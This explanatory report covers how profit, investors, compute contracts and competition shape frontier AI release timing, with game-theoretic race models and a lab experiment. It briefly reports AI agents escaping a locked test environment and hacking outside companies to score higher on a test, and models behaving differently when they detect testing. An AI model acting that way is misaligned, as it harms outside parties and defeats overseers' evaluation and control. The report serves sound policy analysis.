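# Profit and competition in the release of AI systems, and how researchers can influence investment and timing

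## Who decides when an AI model is released, and what presses on them

The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) usually decide when to train a new model, when to let outsiders use it, and how much safety work to do first. The most capable models come from a small group called frontier companies. The best known are Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google. Their models can write software, do research and act on computers with little supervision. Some of these abilities are useful to criminals, and others could cause damage if the model malfunctions. Releasing a model later leaves more time to find and fix such problems, but the company loses sales and may fall behind its rivals.

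Outside checks on the decision to release a model are weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), a research review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Governments have since become more involved. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the Trump administration as an industry gatekeeper, a role it took on after Anthropic disclosed in April that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned on its own to find and exploit old security flaws in widely used software. Even so, the company makes the initial release decision, which is usually final.

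### From funding to release

Developing a frontier AI model starts with a decision to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a trend that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. The chief executive and the board commit the money, but investors and suppliers of computing power can also influence the decision by refusing or setting terms. Much of the spending goes into hardware that the company must reserve before anyone knows how good the model will be.

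A chief executive can delay pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would put off pre-training its latest model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen security and improve alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches human values and intent). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

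Once a model works, the company's staff start using it, and managers decide how freely. Outsiders seldom hear about this step, which matters more now that frontier companies use models to help build new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. The best internal systems are also more capable than anything the public can use. Harm can therefore start well before release. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause training.

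Before release, the company runs evaluations that test what the model can do and how it behaves. Some use fixed sets of questions or tasks. In others, known as red-teaming, people or automated systems attack the model to find its weaknesses. Executives rely on the results when deciding about a release, but a good result is weaker evidence than it looks because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and can behave differently.

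A safety framework is a company's published set of rules tying a model's measured capabilities to the safeguards it must have. It may include a safety bar, the result a model must reach in testing before the next step can go ahead. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, in their thresholds and in what happens when a model crosses one. Anthropic's current framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has sections on risk reports, external review and governance, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. But Anthropic (2026) describes its framework as voluntary, and GovAI noted that its reporting still relies largely on the company's own account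 of itself. The company sets the safety bar, judges whether its models meet it and can change the rules, as Anthropic has done several times.

Release means making the model available outside the company, to selected partners or to everyone. In a staged release, the company gives a small group access first and widens access as evidence about safety comes in. Partners may be business customers, security specialists or testing firms. For instance, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis helped Anthropic evaluate its Claude Fable 5.1 model before the public could use it. Senior management considers the framework, the test results and the sales forecast when deciding when to move from partners to general release. If the company lets people download the model itself, it cannot recall it afterward.

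### Four channels of pressure

The most visible pressure comes from fundraising and share prices. A frontier company has to pay for training before it earns the revenue meant to cover it, so it depends for years on investors who expect growth. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced the largest initial public offering (a first sale of shares to the public) on record, with 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.31 billion. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the offering was about 19% larger than originally planned and that there was also a private sale of shares worth $26 billion. The offering price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts its value at about $1.75 trillion by the close of the first day's trading.

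Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, so buyers at the offering price paid about 22 times current yearly revenue. They were paying mostly for future growth, which depends on models that do not exist yet, and this gave them a reason to dislike delay. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day Amodei announced the postponement. The rise is evidence against the idea that caution automatically lowers a company's share price. It does not show that investors liked the delay, because Amodei's essay also called for rules that would slow competitors, and other news may have affected the price. Anthropic's shareholders exert pressure mainly through the share price, because the company's voting structure leaves them few other means.

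Computing contracts also put pressure on releases, though less visibly. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure. That equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The payments are spread over many years, and the company expects long-term capacity to cost less than what it now buys at short notice. But because the payments are largely fixed and revenue can fall short, a company in that position needs each new model to sell roughly on time.

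Anthropic's expenses grew faster than its revenue in the third quarter. Revenue rose about 47%, after growing about 144% in the previous quarter, while operating expenses went from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. An operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million, which Anthropic attributed mainly to expensive short-term computing. The pressure to release models is about whether revenue in 2028 or 2030 will cover commitments made in 2026, rather than about meeting next month's payroll. The loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations, and the company held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

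Customers are the third channel. A business that reaches a model over the internet can often switch to a competitor's with modest changes to its software, and public rankings make it easy to see who is ahead. The best-known independent one is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores on coding, science, office work and general knowledge. In autumn 2026 the top of it did not stay still:

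- On 1 September Claude Fable 5.1 led with 66 points, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reported.
- On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 first at 58, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.
- By 11 November Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 65, according to O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*.

First place therefore passed to a different model at least twice in about ten weeks. All three leaders came from Anthropic, but these snapshots would miss a competitor that led for a week or two in between. The scores are also not comparable across the whole period. Artificial Analysis (2026) brought forward a revision of its tests on 4 September because the frontier was "moving so quickly" and replaced the index again on 27 October, so new tests may explain part of the changes in ranking.

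The companies care about rankings, but how much a ranking affects customers' choices is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed Anthropic's slower third quarter largely to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals' in practical use. He noted that users disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Yet an Anthropic model led the index for at least part of that quarter. Customers also care about price and speed. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that the November leader averaged 44 minutes and $26.54 per test task. That is too slow and expensive for much everyday work. Competition also pushes prices down. Price cuts that came with new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the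 second and third quarters. A company that falls behind can lose customers or keep them by charging less, and releasing a newer model is the obvious way to avoid both.

The last channel of pressure is staff pay, which at frontier companies comes partly in shares. The people who test a model and might argue for holding it back therefore have a financial stake in the outcome. An Anthropic employee with $1 million of shares at the offering price would have held about $1.17 million at the end of the first day's trading and $1.28 million on 30 November. Shares also help a company recruit, but only while candidates expect the price to rise.

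It is hard to say how much owning shares affects anyone's judgment. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking Washington to support an international means of slowing AI development, so owning shares does not stop employees from speaking out. The signatories also wrote that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", which suggests that many of them feel pressure through the other three channels at least as strongly as from their own shares.

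### Why safety spending can fall short, and why it does not fall to zero

Suppose, using invented figures, that another month of testing would cost a company $1 billion in lost sales and remove a 1% chance of an accident doing $500 billion of damage. The month would prevent an expected $5 billion of damage to society. But if courts and angry customers would make the company bear only $20 billion of the damage from an accident, the month would save the company an expected $200 million. That is less than the $1 billion in lost sales, so even a careful and well-informed company would have a financial reason to release at once.

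Economists call it a market failure when the cost of making a product leaves out some of the harm it does to others. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect this in AI. Many harms fall on people who never bought the product, such as those whose faces appear in fake intimate images. Other harms are spread thinly over many people, arrive years later, or are hard to trace. Legal liability is also uncertain. A victim may have to show which design choice caused the injury, when the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the business that deployed it and the person who typed the request all contributed to the result.

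Even a perfectly clear law would not close the gap for the worst accidents. A company's shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, and insurance would not cover the rest. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Other people would bear any harm beyond the company's assets and insurance.

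The same logic applies to individuals. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, describes a person who must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call the project off, and who believes the model has a 1% chance of threatening humanity. If this person values humanity's future at ten times their own career, calling off the project is worth a tenth of a career to them, and they go ahead if stopping would set their career back by more than that. If they also think somebody else would deploy a similar model anyway, they have even less reason to stop. The risk can look small to each person deciding, but a hundred independent choices at 1% each add up to about a 63% chance of disaster.

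Rivalry makes the shortfall worse, because a firm that spends time on testing can lose customers to a less careful competitor. Game theorists have modelled this effect formally. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgments of 272 experts, includes the view that market forces will probably push firms to release models even when they privately expect outsized harm.

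Companies nonetheless spend a good deal on safety, partly for commercial reasons. In 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Business customers who want to give real work to AI agents need agents that follow instructions, so part of what researchers call safety is also product quality. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition need not reduce safety everywhere, since liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can all change the result. Accidents also harm the company that has them, as OpenAI's interrupted training run showed. A visible disaster invites regulation too, so every frontier company has a reason to avoid causing one.

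These motives are real, but they work best where the harm is quick, public and easy to attribute to one company, and worst where the market failure is largest. Restraint does not always help a company's reputation, either. After Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and the company has warned investors that customers may delay or forgo purchases because of the dispute. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods they already had, and better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

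### Where researchers stand

What researchers can do depends mostly on where they work. Staff see unreleased models and attend internal meetings. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also let staff report suspected breaches anonymously to a designated officer. Outside evaluators see what the company chooses to show them, which is sometimes a lot. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Academics mostly work with public models, and few universities could afford to repeat a frontier training run. Advisers may never work with a model directly, but they can influence investment and law, which shape decisions long before a company sets a release date.

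| Position | Usual access | Decisions within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Unreleased models, test results, internal plans | Start of pre-training, internal use, the safety bar, staged and general release |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the company grants, often for a short time | Staged and general release, through test findings; the content of risk reports |
| Academic | Public models and published documents | Which tests and safeguards companies adopt; seldom the date of a particular release |
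| Adviser to investors | Financial filings, and sometimes private briefings | Whether to fund a company, and on what terms |
| Adviser to government | Company disclosures and official test results | Legal duties to test, report or wait, which bind every later release |

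## How competition shortens safety work

Rivals give a company a reason to hurry even beyond the damage it can leave to others. Take two companies, A and B, with invented numbers throughout. They share a market worth $200 billion, and each can develop its next model slowly, with thorough safety work, or fast, with less. If both move at the same speed, they split the market evenly. If only one is fast, it takes $150 billion and leaves its rival $50 billion. Speed also raises the chance of a disaster that would wipe out both companies: 10% if both are slow, 20% if one is fast and 40% if both are. Multiplying each company's share by the chance of avoiding disaster gives what it can expect to earn, in billions of dollars:

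| | B is slow | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is slow** | A 90, B 90 | A 40, B 120 |
| **A is fast** | A 120, B 40 | A 60, B 60 |

A expects to earn more by going fast, whether B goes slowly ($120 billion against $90 billion) or fast ($60 billion against $40 billion). B faces the same choice, so both go fast and each expects $60 billion, although each would have expected $90 billion if both had gone slowly. Neither company has misjudged the danger, and a more careful risk assessment would not change what either does.

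Economists call it a collective action problem when each member of a group does what is best for itself and the whole group ends up worse off. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied this idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competition could lead companies to underinvest in safety, and that responsible development may therefore depend on companies cooperating.

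The table assumes that speed wins customers and that there are only two companies, each choosing once. Researchers have built more detailed models that change these assumptions, and their conclusions about what would slow a race differ as a result.

### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that no disaster follows, so a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's victory. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

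Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing. A team's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can still win by choosing slightly less than s − 0.2, so winning is worth just under s − 0.2 to it. Accepting defeat is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is how much the teams mind losing compared with disaster. The second team therefore accepts defeat only if s is no higher than 0.2 ÷ e. If the teams mind losing as much as disaster (e = 1), the leader can choose safety of only 0.2 without losing, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.4, and the chance is 60%.

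In this model, the leading team gives up some of its lead when it works on safety. Extra teams are dangerous because they shrink the average lead. If capabilities are spread evenly over some range, the average gap between the best and second-best teams is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can both raise the danger, especially where taking risks matters more than skill.

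They also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that does not know how it compares with its rivals cannot tell whether cutting safety would change the result. If two teams learn that they are equally capable, each knows that cutting safety slightly more than the other would win the race, so they undercut each other until no safety remains.

Later work qualifies both results. Emery-Xu's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* reports that races are usually safer when competitors' capabilities are public, because competitors who learn they are far apart compete less. The exception is a race in which small differences in capability decide the winner. Under the 2013 rules, the highest score wins by any margin, so the two findings are compatible. Which one applies to AI companies depends on whether being a month ahead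 wins most of the market or only a little more of it.

The effect of the number of rivals is less settled. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) analysed players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them once it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. The case for keeping the number of AI companies small therefore depends on which kind of model is right.

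Companies have a reason to agree on higher safety before they know who will lead, however many of them there are. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the 2013 model to study a promise by companies to share exceptionally large profits. Averaged over all the ways capability might turn out, each of n companies has the same chance of winning, so its expected payoff is the average level of safety multiplied by 1 − e(n − 1)/n. The second factor does not depend on how hard anyone races, so when the companies cut safety, they gain nothing on average and all face more risk.

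### A race in numbers

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the problem for three frontier companies during what he calls the takeoff period. This period begins with an AI model that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The main inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the period takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning loss of control of AI or a failure on a similar scale. These inputs are the forecasters' judgments, and Gan presents the results as an illustrative scenario.

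**Splitting the compute.** A company divides its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) among three uses: serving customers (i), research into more capable models (x) and safety research (s). The shares add up to one:

i + x + s = 1

At full speed, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles its pace. Halving the research share to 25% therefore delays the end of the period from 18 months to only 22.1 months.

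**The hazard rate.** The hazard rate, λ, is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet:

λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and k × speed is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the danger at every later stage by about 0.36. Going slower means spending more months with dangerous models, but knowing more about safety during each month.

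**From hazard to probability.** Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of catastrophe is:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a total hazard, H, of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe, P, of about 11%. P is slightly below 12% because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if none happened earlier. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Gan assigns three quarters of that H to the second half of the capability gain, which companies at full speed complete in the last three months. The hazard in those months therefore averages about 35% a month.

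**The value of a month's delay.** Gan defines the value of a month as the fall in H from finishing one month later. At the racing pace, this is 8.3% a month, so if all three companies took one month longer, H would fall by about 0.083 and the chance of catastrophe would drop from 75% to roughly 73%.

Whether a company wants that month depends on what it would give up. Finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25% to it because money now is better than money later. It is worth another 2.5% because a head start improves the company's chance of winning the commercial prize. The total gain from hurrying is 2.75%. On the other side, the company's own research produces only a third of the industry's hazard, so slowing down alone removes only a third of what a joint delay would remove. It will accept the delay only if the full value of the month is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. In general,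 with N companies, a company accepts a month of delay when the value of the month reaches:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain (one half), and κ measures how much finishing early improves a company's odds of winning the prize. With Gan's κ of 0.075, a company that finishes a year before two rivals that finish together has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three finish together.

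The formula separates two reasons for racing. The first is the hazard externality: a company hurries more because others bear most of the danger its speed adds. This raises the threshold for accepting a month of delay from 0.25% to 0.75%. The second is the contest effect, the desire to arrive before rivals, which adds the remaining 7.5 percentage points. If a month of delay were worth 8.3%, companies moved only by impatience and the hazard externality would slow down until its value fell to 0.75%.

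Gan chose κ so that the companies in the model would put exactly 50% of their compute into research, and he acknowledges that this choice largely determines the contest's share of the gap. The 7.5 points therefore show how strong the contest would have to be if nothing else explained the racing, and are not a measurement of its actual strength. The model leaves out pressure from investors and computing contracts, which in a real company would probably account for some of what the model attributes to the contest.

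### What changes the result, and what barely does

A common rule limiting the speed of every competing company makes the largest difference in Gan's scenario. It removes the reward for being early, since all the companies arrive at the same time, and it makes them account for all of the hazard they face as a group.

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
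|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Racing, but each company counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last row is close to a halt in capability research, which no government or group of companies is likely to keep up for almost six years. The 47% in the second row is a more realistic guide to what an agreement could achieve. Both versions of the common rule maximise the companies' joint profits and ignore harm to everyone else. So even a purely selfish cartel would take nearly four times as long as racing companies, and a rule that also included the public's losses would be slower still.

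Racing has two causes, the contest for the prize and the hazard externality, and it takes both to produce the 75%. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the unlimited common rule, but removing it after the externality closes only 39%. The order matters because the externality multiplies the effect of the contest. A company that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight, relative to the hazard, to every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

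Extra safety spending reduces risk less than coordination does. If every company had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk in a race would fall only from 75% to 53.6%, partly because the companies would respond by moving 75% of their compute into capability research. Under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1% with a 25% safety share and 5.8% with a 5% share, so nearly all of the further fall comes from coordination. Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026 to leave the race as fast as before because it covers safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

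Companies would respond similarly to better safety research. If each month of work produced 25% more safety knowledge and the companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall to 63%. Because they would speed up, it would fall only to 66%. Speeding up would cancel about a quarter of the improvement, so the research would still be worth doing. This response is probably weaker in reality than in the model. The model assumes that companies earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so they lose no revenue by moving compute away from customers. A real company that did so would lose the revenue that pays for its next AI model.

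One company acting alone would achieve part of the risk reduction that a common rule would. If a single company cut its research to 0.06%, its two rivals would slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall by 18 points to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction available if all three made the same cut. A milder cut, to 10% research, would bring the risk to 68%, compared with 52% if all three made it. The 18-point fall is large in absolute terms, but the company would have to nearly halt its research and give up most of its chance at the prize.

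Gan calculates that if every company published all its capability findings at once, they would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them. No company could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also advance everyone's models and raise the hazard for all of them, so each would have to weigh the whole hazard against its own gain from finishing sooner.

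Real publication would fall well short of this. A delay of a few months would give the publisher a head start, any research kept private would give developers a reason to race again, and foreign competitors could read the findings too. The model also counts only loss of control over AI as a catastrophe, so it leaves out the risk that openness could make it easier for criminals to build dangerous systems. The result shows what drives the race, but it is a poor argument for publishing everything.

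Gan tests where his results stop holding by lowering the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. At 25%, a common rule still cuts the chance to 3.8%, but the contest explains only 44% of the gap on average. Below about 11.8%, impatience and the hazard externality alone push companies past the 50% research share, and no value of κ fits the scenario. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those surveys do not ask about a full-speed race, in which the risk should be higher, but many researchers would probably still choose a figure near or below 11.8%.

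It also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger then falls in fewer months, so lingering at each stage is more dangerous and delay helps less. If κ stays at its original value, companies race even harder when takeoff is this short. The results depend most on the assumption that safety knowledge builds up over time. Without it, delay only adds months of exposure, and companies would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

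### When rivals can respond to each other

In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period. No company can punish a rival for breaking a promise, so a voluntary pledge to slow down collapses. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. Under some conditions, voluntary restraint holds.

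In their model safety research advances at a steady rate, g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the leading company's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point a disaster can end both companies' profits, and it becomes more likely as the gap widens. Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's. The result depends on the effective hazard, which summarises how dangerous it is for both companies to race from the edge of safety:

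- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting joint pacing is not. (Pacing means deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up.)
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

In one example from the middle range, g is 0.5, α is 2, β is 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Two evenly matched companies earn 0.40 for each unit of their starting profit if they pace together and 0.345 if both race. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced too. Both companies would earn more by pacing together, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

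The invented payoff table shows the same pattern if speed is more dangerous. Suppose the chance of disaster is 45% when one company goes fast and 50% when both do. Against a slow rival, a company now earns $82.5 billion by going fast, less than the $90 billion it earns by going slowly. Against a fast rival, it still earns more by going fast, $50 billion compared with $27.5 billion. Each company's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, so a believable promise to go slowly can change the outcome.

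Fudenberg and Koh show that higher danger, faster safety progress and more patient companies all make pacing easier to sustain. Because patience matters, investors have some influence. A company whose backers want quick returns has less reason to protect distant profits. A race is still possible even when safety progress is nearly as fast as the companies' top speed. Starting late also makes restraint harder. If safety research is far behind, the leader would have to give up so much growth and stay exposed to disaster for so long while waiting that it prefers to keep racing.

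Secrecy matters more in this model than almost anything else a researcher could influence. Rivals may not learn about a company's best internal models for months, and a company that breaks an agreement can use that time to build a lead that its rival cannot quickly close. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if rivals find out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator such as METR inside a company to shorten the delay.

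Their conclusion about information is the reverse of the one Armstrong and colleagues reached, because the two accounts treat timing differently. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams choose their level of safety once, so knowing that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners. The second account assumes that companies can keep adjusting, so a company that knows what its rival is doing can respond if the rival breaks an agreement, and the prospect of that response discourages violations. This account fits AI companies better on this point, since they adjust their plans all the time. Disclosure still carries a risk, because companies with no agreement to protect could start rushing when they learn that a rival has caught up.

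The model has only two companies, and safety research advances at the same rate however much they spend. The companies also agree on how large the danger is. Two executives whose risk estimates fall on opposite sides of a cutoff could disagree about whether pacing is worthwhile, and this may be the largest practical obstacle to pacing.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or outdo people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, dividing the same total resources among more companies shifts spending toward speed and raises existential risk. Gan's figures follow the same pattern, rising from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Polborn's earlier model gave the opposite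 result, which shows how much the effect of adding competitors depends on a model's set-up.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of companies, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda, who teaches at the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, explained to the school (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. Giving each company more resources lowers the risk when there are fewer companies than the critical number, because some of the money goes to safety, but raises it when there are more. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few companies.

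The model could explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. A rule that binds every company reduces the pressure on each to keep up, so an executive can sincerely want one and also expect to profit from it. Amodei's decision in November to delay one training run while calling for rules on competitors is consistent with both motives, but it doesn't show which mattered more.

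The economists are more hopeful than Gan that one company's restraint would slow its rivals. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model with three companies, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would keep without winning, and by speeding up if it is worth less. His baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that amount. A researcher who wants one company to slow down first should therefore find out how much its rivals believe they would still be worth if they didn't win.

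### People in a laboratory race

All these models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a simple race. Volunteers recruited online played in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

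The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Unsafe moves also earned more points in each round. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the player's moves that were unsafe. If every move was unsafe, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

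A nine-round game at the 90% maximum shows the temptation to choose unsafe. Two players who always chose safe would each earn 59 points. A player who made a single unsafe move against a safe rival would win outright with only a 10% chance of a setback, and could expect about 99 points. If both players always chose unsafe, each could expect about 7 points.

The results did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered before collecting data. From the second round on, players chose unsafe about equally often in the 60% group (55.8% of the time) and the 90% group (56.4%). Players' risk-taking in a separate gambling task did not predict unsafe choices either. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that players did not behave as the original model predicted. That group chose unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time, so players did respond to risk when it was very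 low.

The more interesting findings came from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. After a rival's unsafe move, the odds that a player would choose unsafe were roughly double (1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis). Falling behind had a less reliable effect. In the most detailed analysis, players who were behind chose unsafe more often if both players had just chosen safe, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers did not account for a player's first move. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is therefore weaker than the evidence that players copy each other.

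Even the evidence that players copy a rival's unsafe moves is somewhat uncertain. In the preregistered regression, which gives each group its own baseline, the effect of a rival's unsafe move was smaller and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Players in the same pair influence each other throughout the game, so a link between one player's move and the other's next move does not prove that the first caused the second.

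A game played for £2 can test whether people facing a rival tend to match what the rival does. That bears on Fudenberg and Koh's argument that companies keep to an agreement because they expect rivals to match a breach. The game cannot show how often an AI company would cut a safety test, because a company decides through managers, lawyers and a board, with far more money and its reputation at stake. The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it does not measure how much unsafe behaviour competition caused. By design, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment left out the hazard externality, the harm to others that is central to the worry about AI.

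### Which part of the problem each lever changes

Researchers who want to slow a race or make it safer can use the formulas to see what a proposal would change. The figures below come from Gan's 75% scenario, except for the last two rows, which draw on Fudenberg and Koh. The figures are more useful for comparing proposals than for predicting results.

| Lever | What it changes | Result in the model |
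|---|---|---|
| Delay or restraint by one company | That company's speed, and so its part of H | 27% to 30% of the reduction in risk from the same restraint by everyone |
| Common rule | The value at which companies accept a month of delay, from 8.3% to 0.25% | Risk falls to 6%, or to 47% if the delay can last at most a year |
| More productive safety research | S, the stock of safety knowledge | Risk falls, but faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain |
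| Liability for all the hazard a company's research adds | The share of the hazard that the company counts | Risk falls to 33% if the contest continues |
| Shared profits, or a smaller reward for being first | π or κ | Risk falls to 12% if arriving early earns nothing |
| Conditional commitment to slow down if rivals do | What each company expects the other to do | Can replace racing with pacing where both are stable |
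| Outside evaluators with access to internal models | The time before rivals discover a breach | Makes pacing easier to sustain at moderate danger |

Pressure from staff or customers can change more than one of these terms. A campaign that delays one release temporarily reduces one company's speed. If customers began to prefer the supplier with better safety evidence, an early release would win fewer of them, so κ would fall and every company would have less reason to hurry. Delays inside a company also work better alongside outside evaluation, because rivals can only respond to restraint they can see and believe.

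## How to tell whether commercial pressure changed a release

The models of racing explain why a company might cut its testing short, but they don't show whether one did so before a particular release. Outsiders usually have to judge that from news reports, company statements and a few dates. They have to compare the release with the one the company would have made without pressure from rivals, investors or growth targets. Pressure can bring the date forward, shrink the tests, change which results count or change the model itself, so it can alter even a release that comes out on schedule.

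### The procedure

1. Fix the timeline. Note when the company finished the version it released, when testers received it, when the model came out and when the company changed or withdrew it. Find out, too, what release date managers had planned and when they chose it. Without the planned date, nobody can show that a release came early.
2. Compare the testing window with the windows for earlier models and with the time that known problems took to surface. If testers needed two months to find a dangerous ability in an earlier model, one week is probably too little for the next, unless the tests have become faster or the testers now know where to look.
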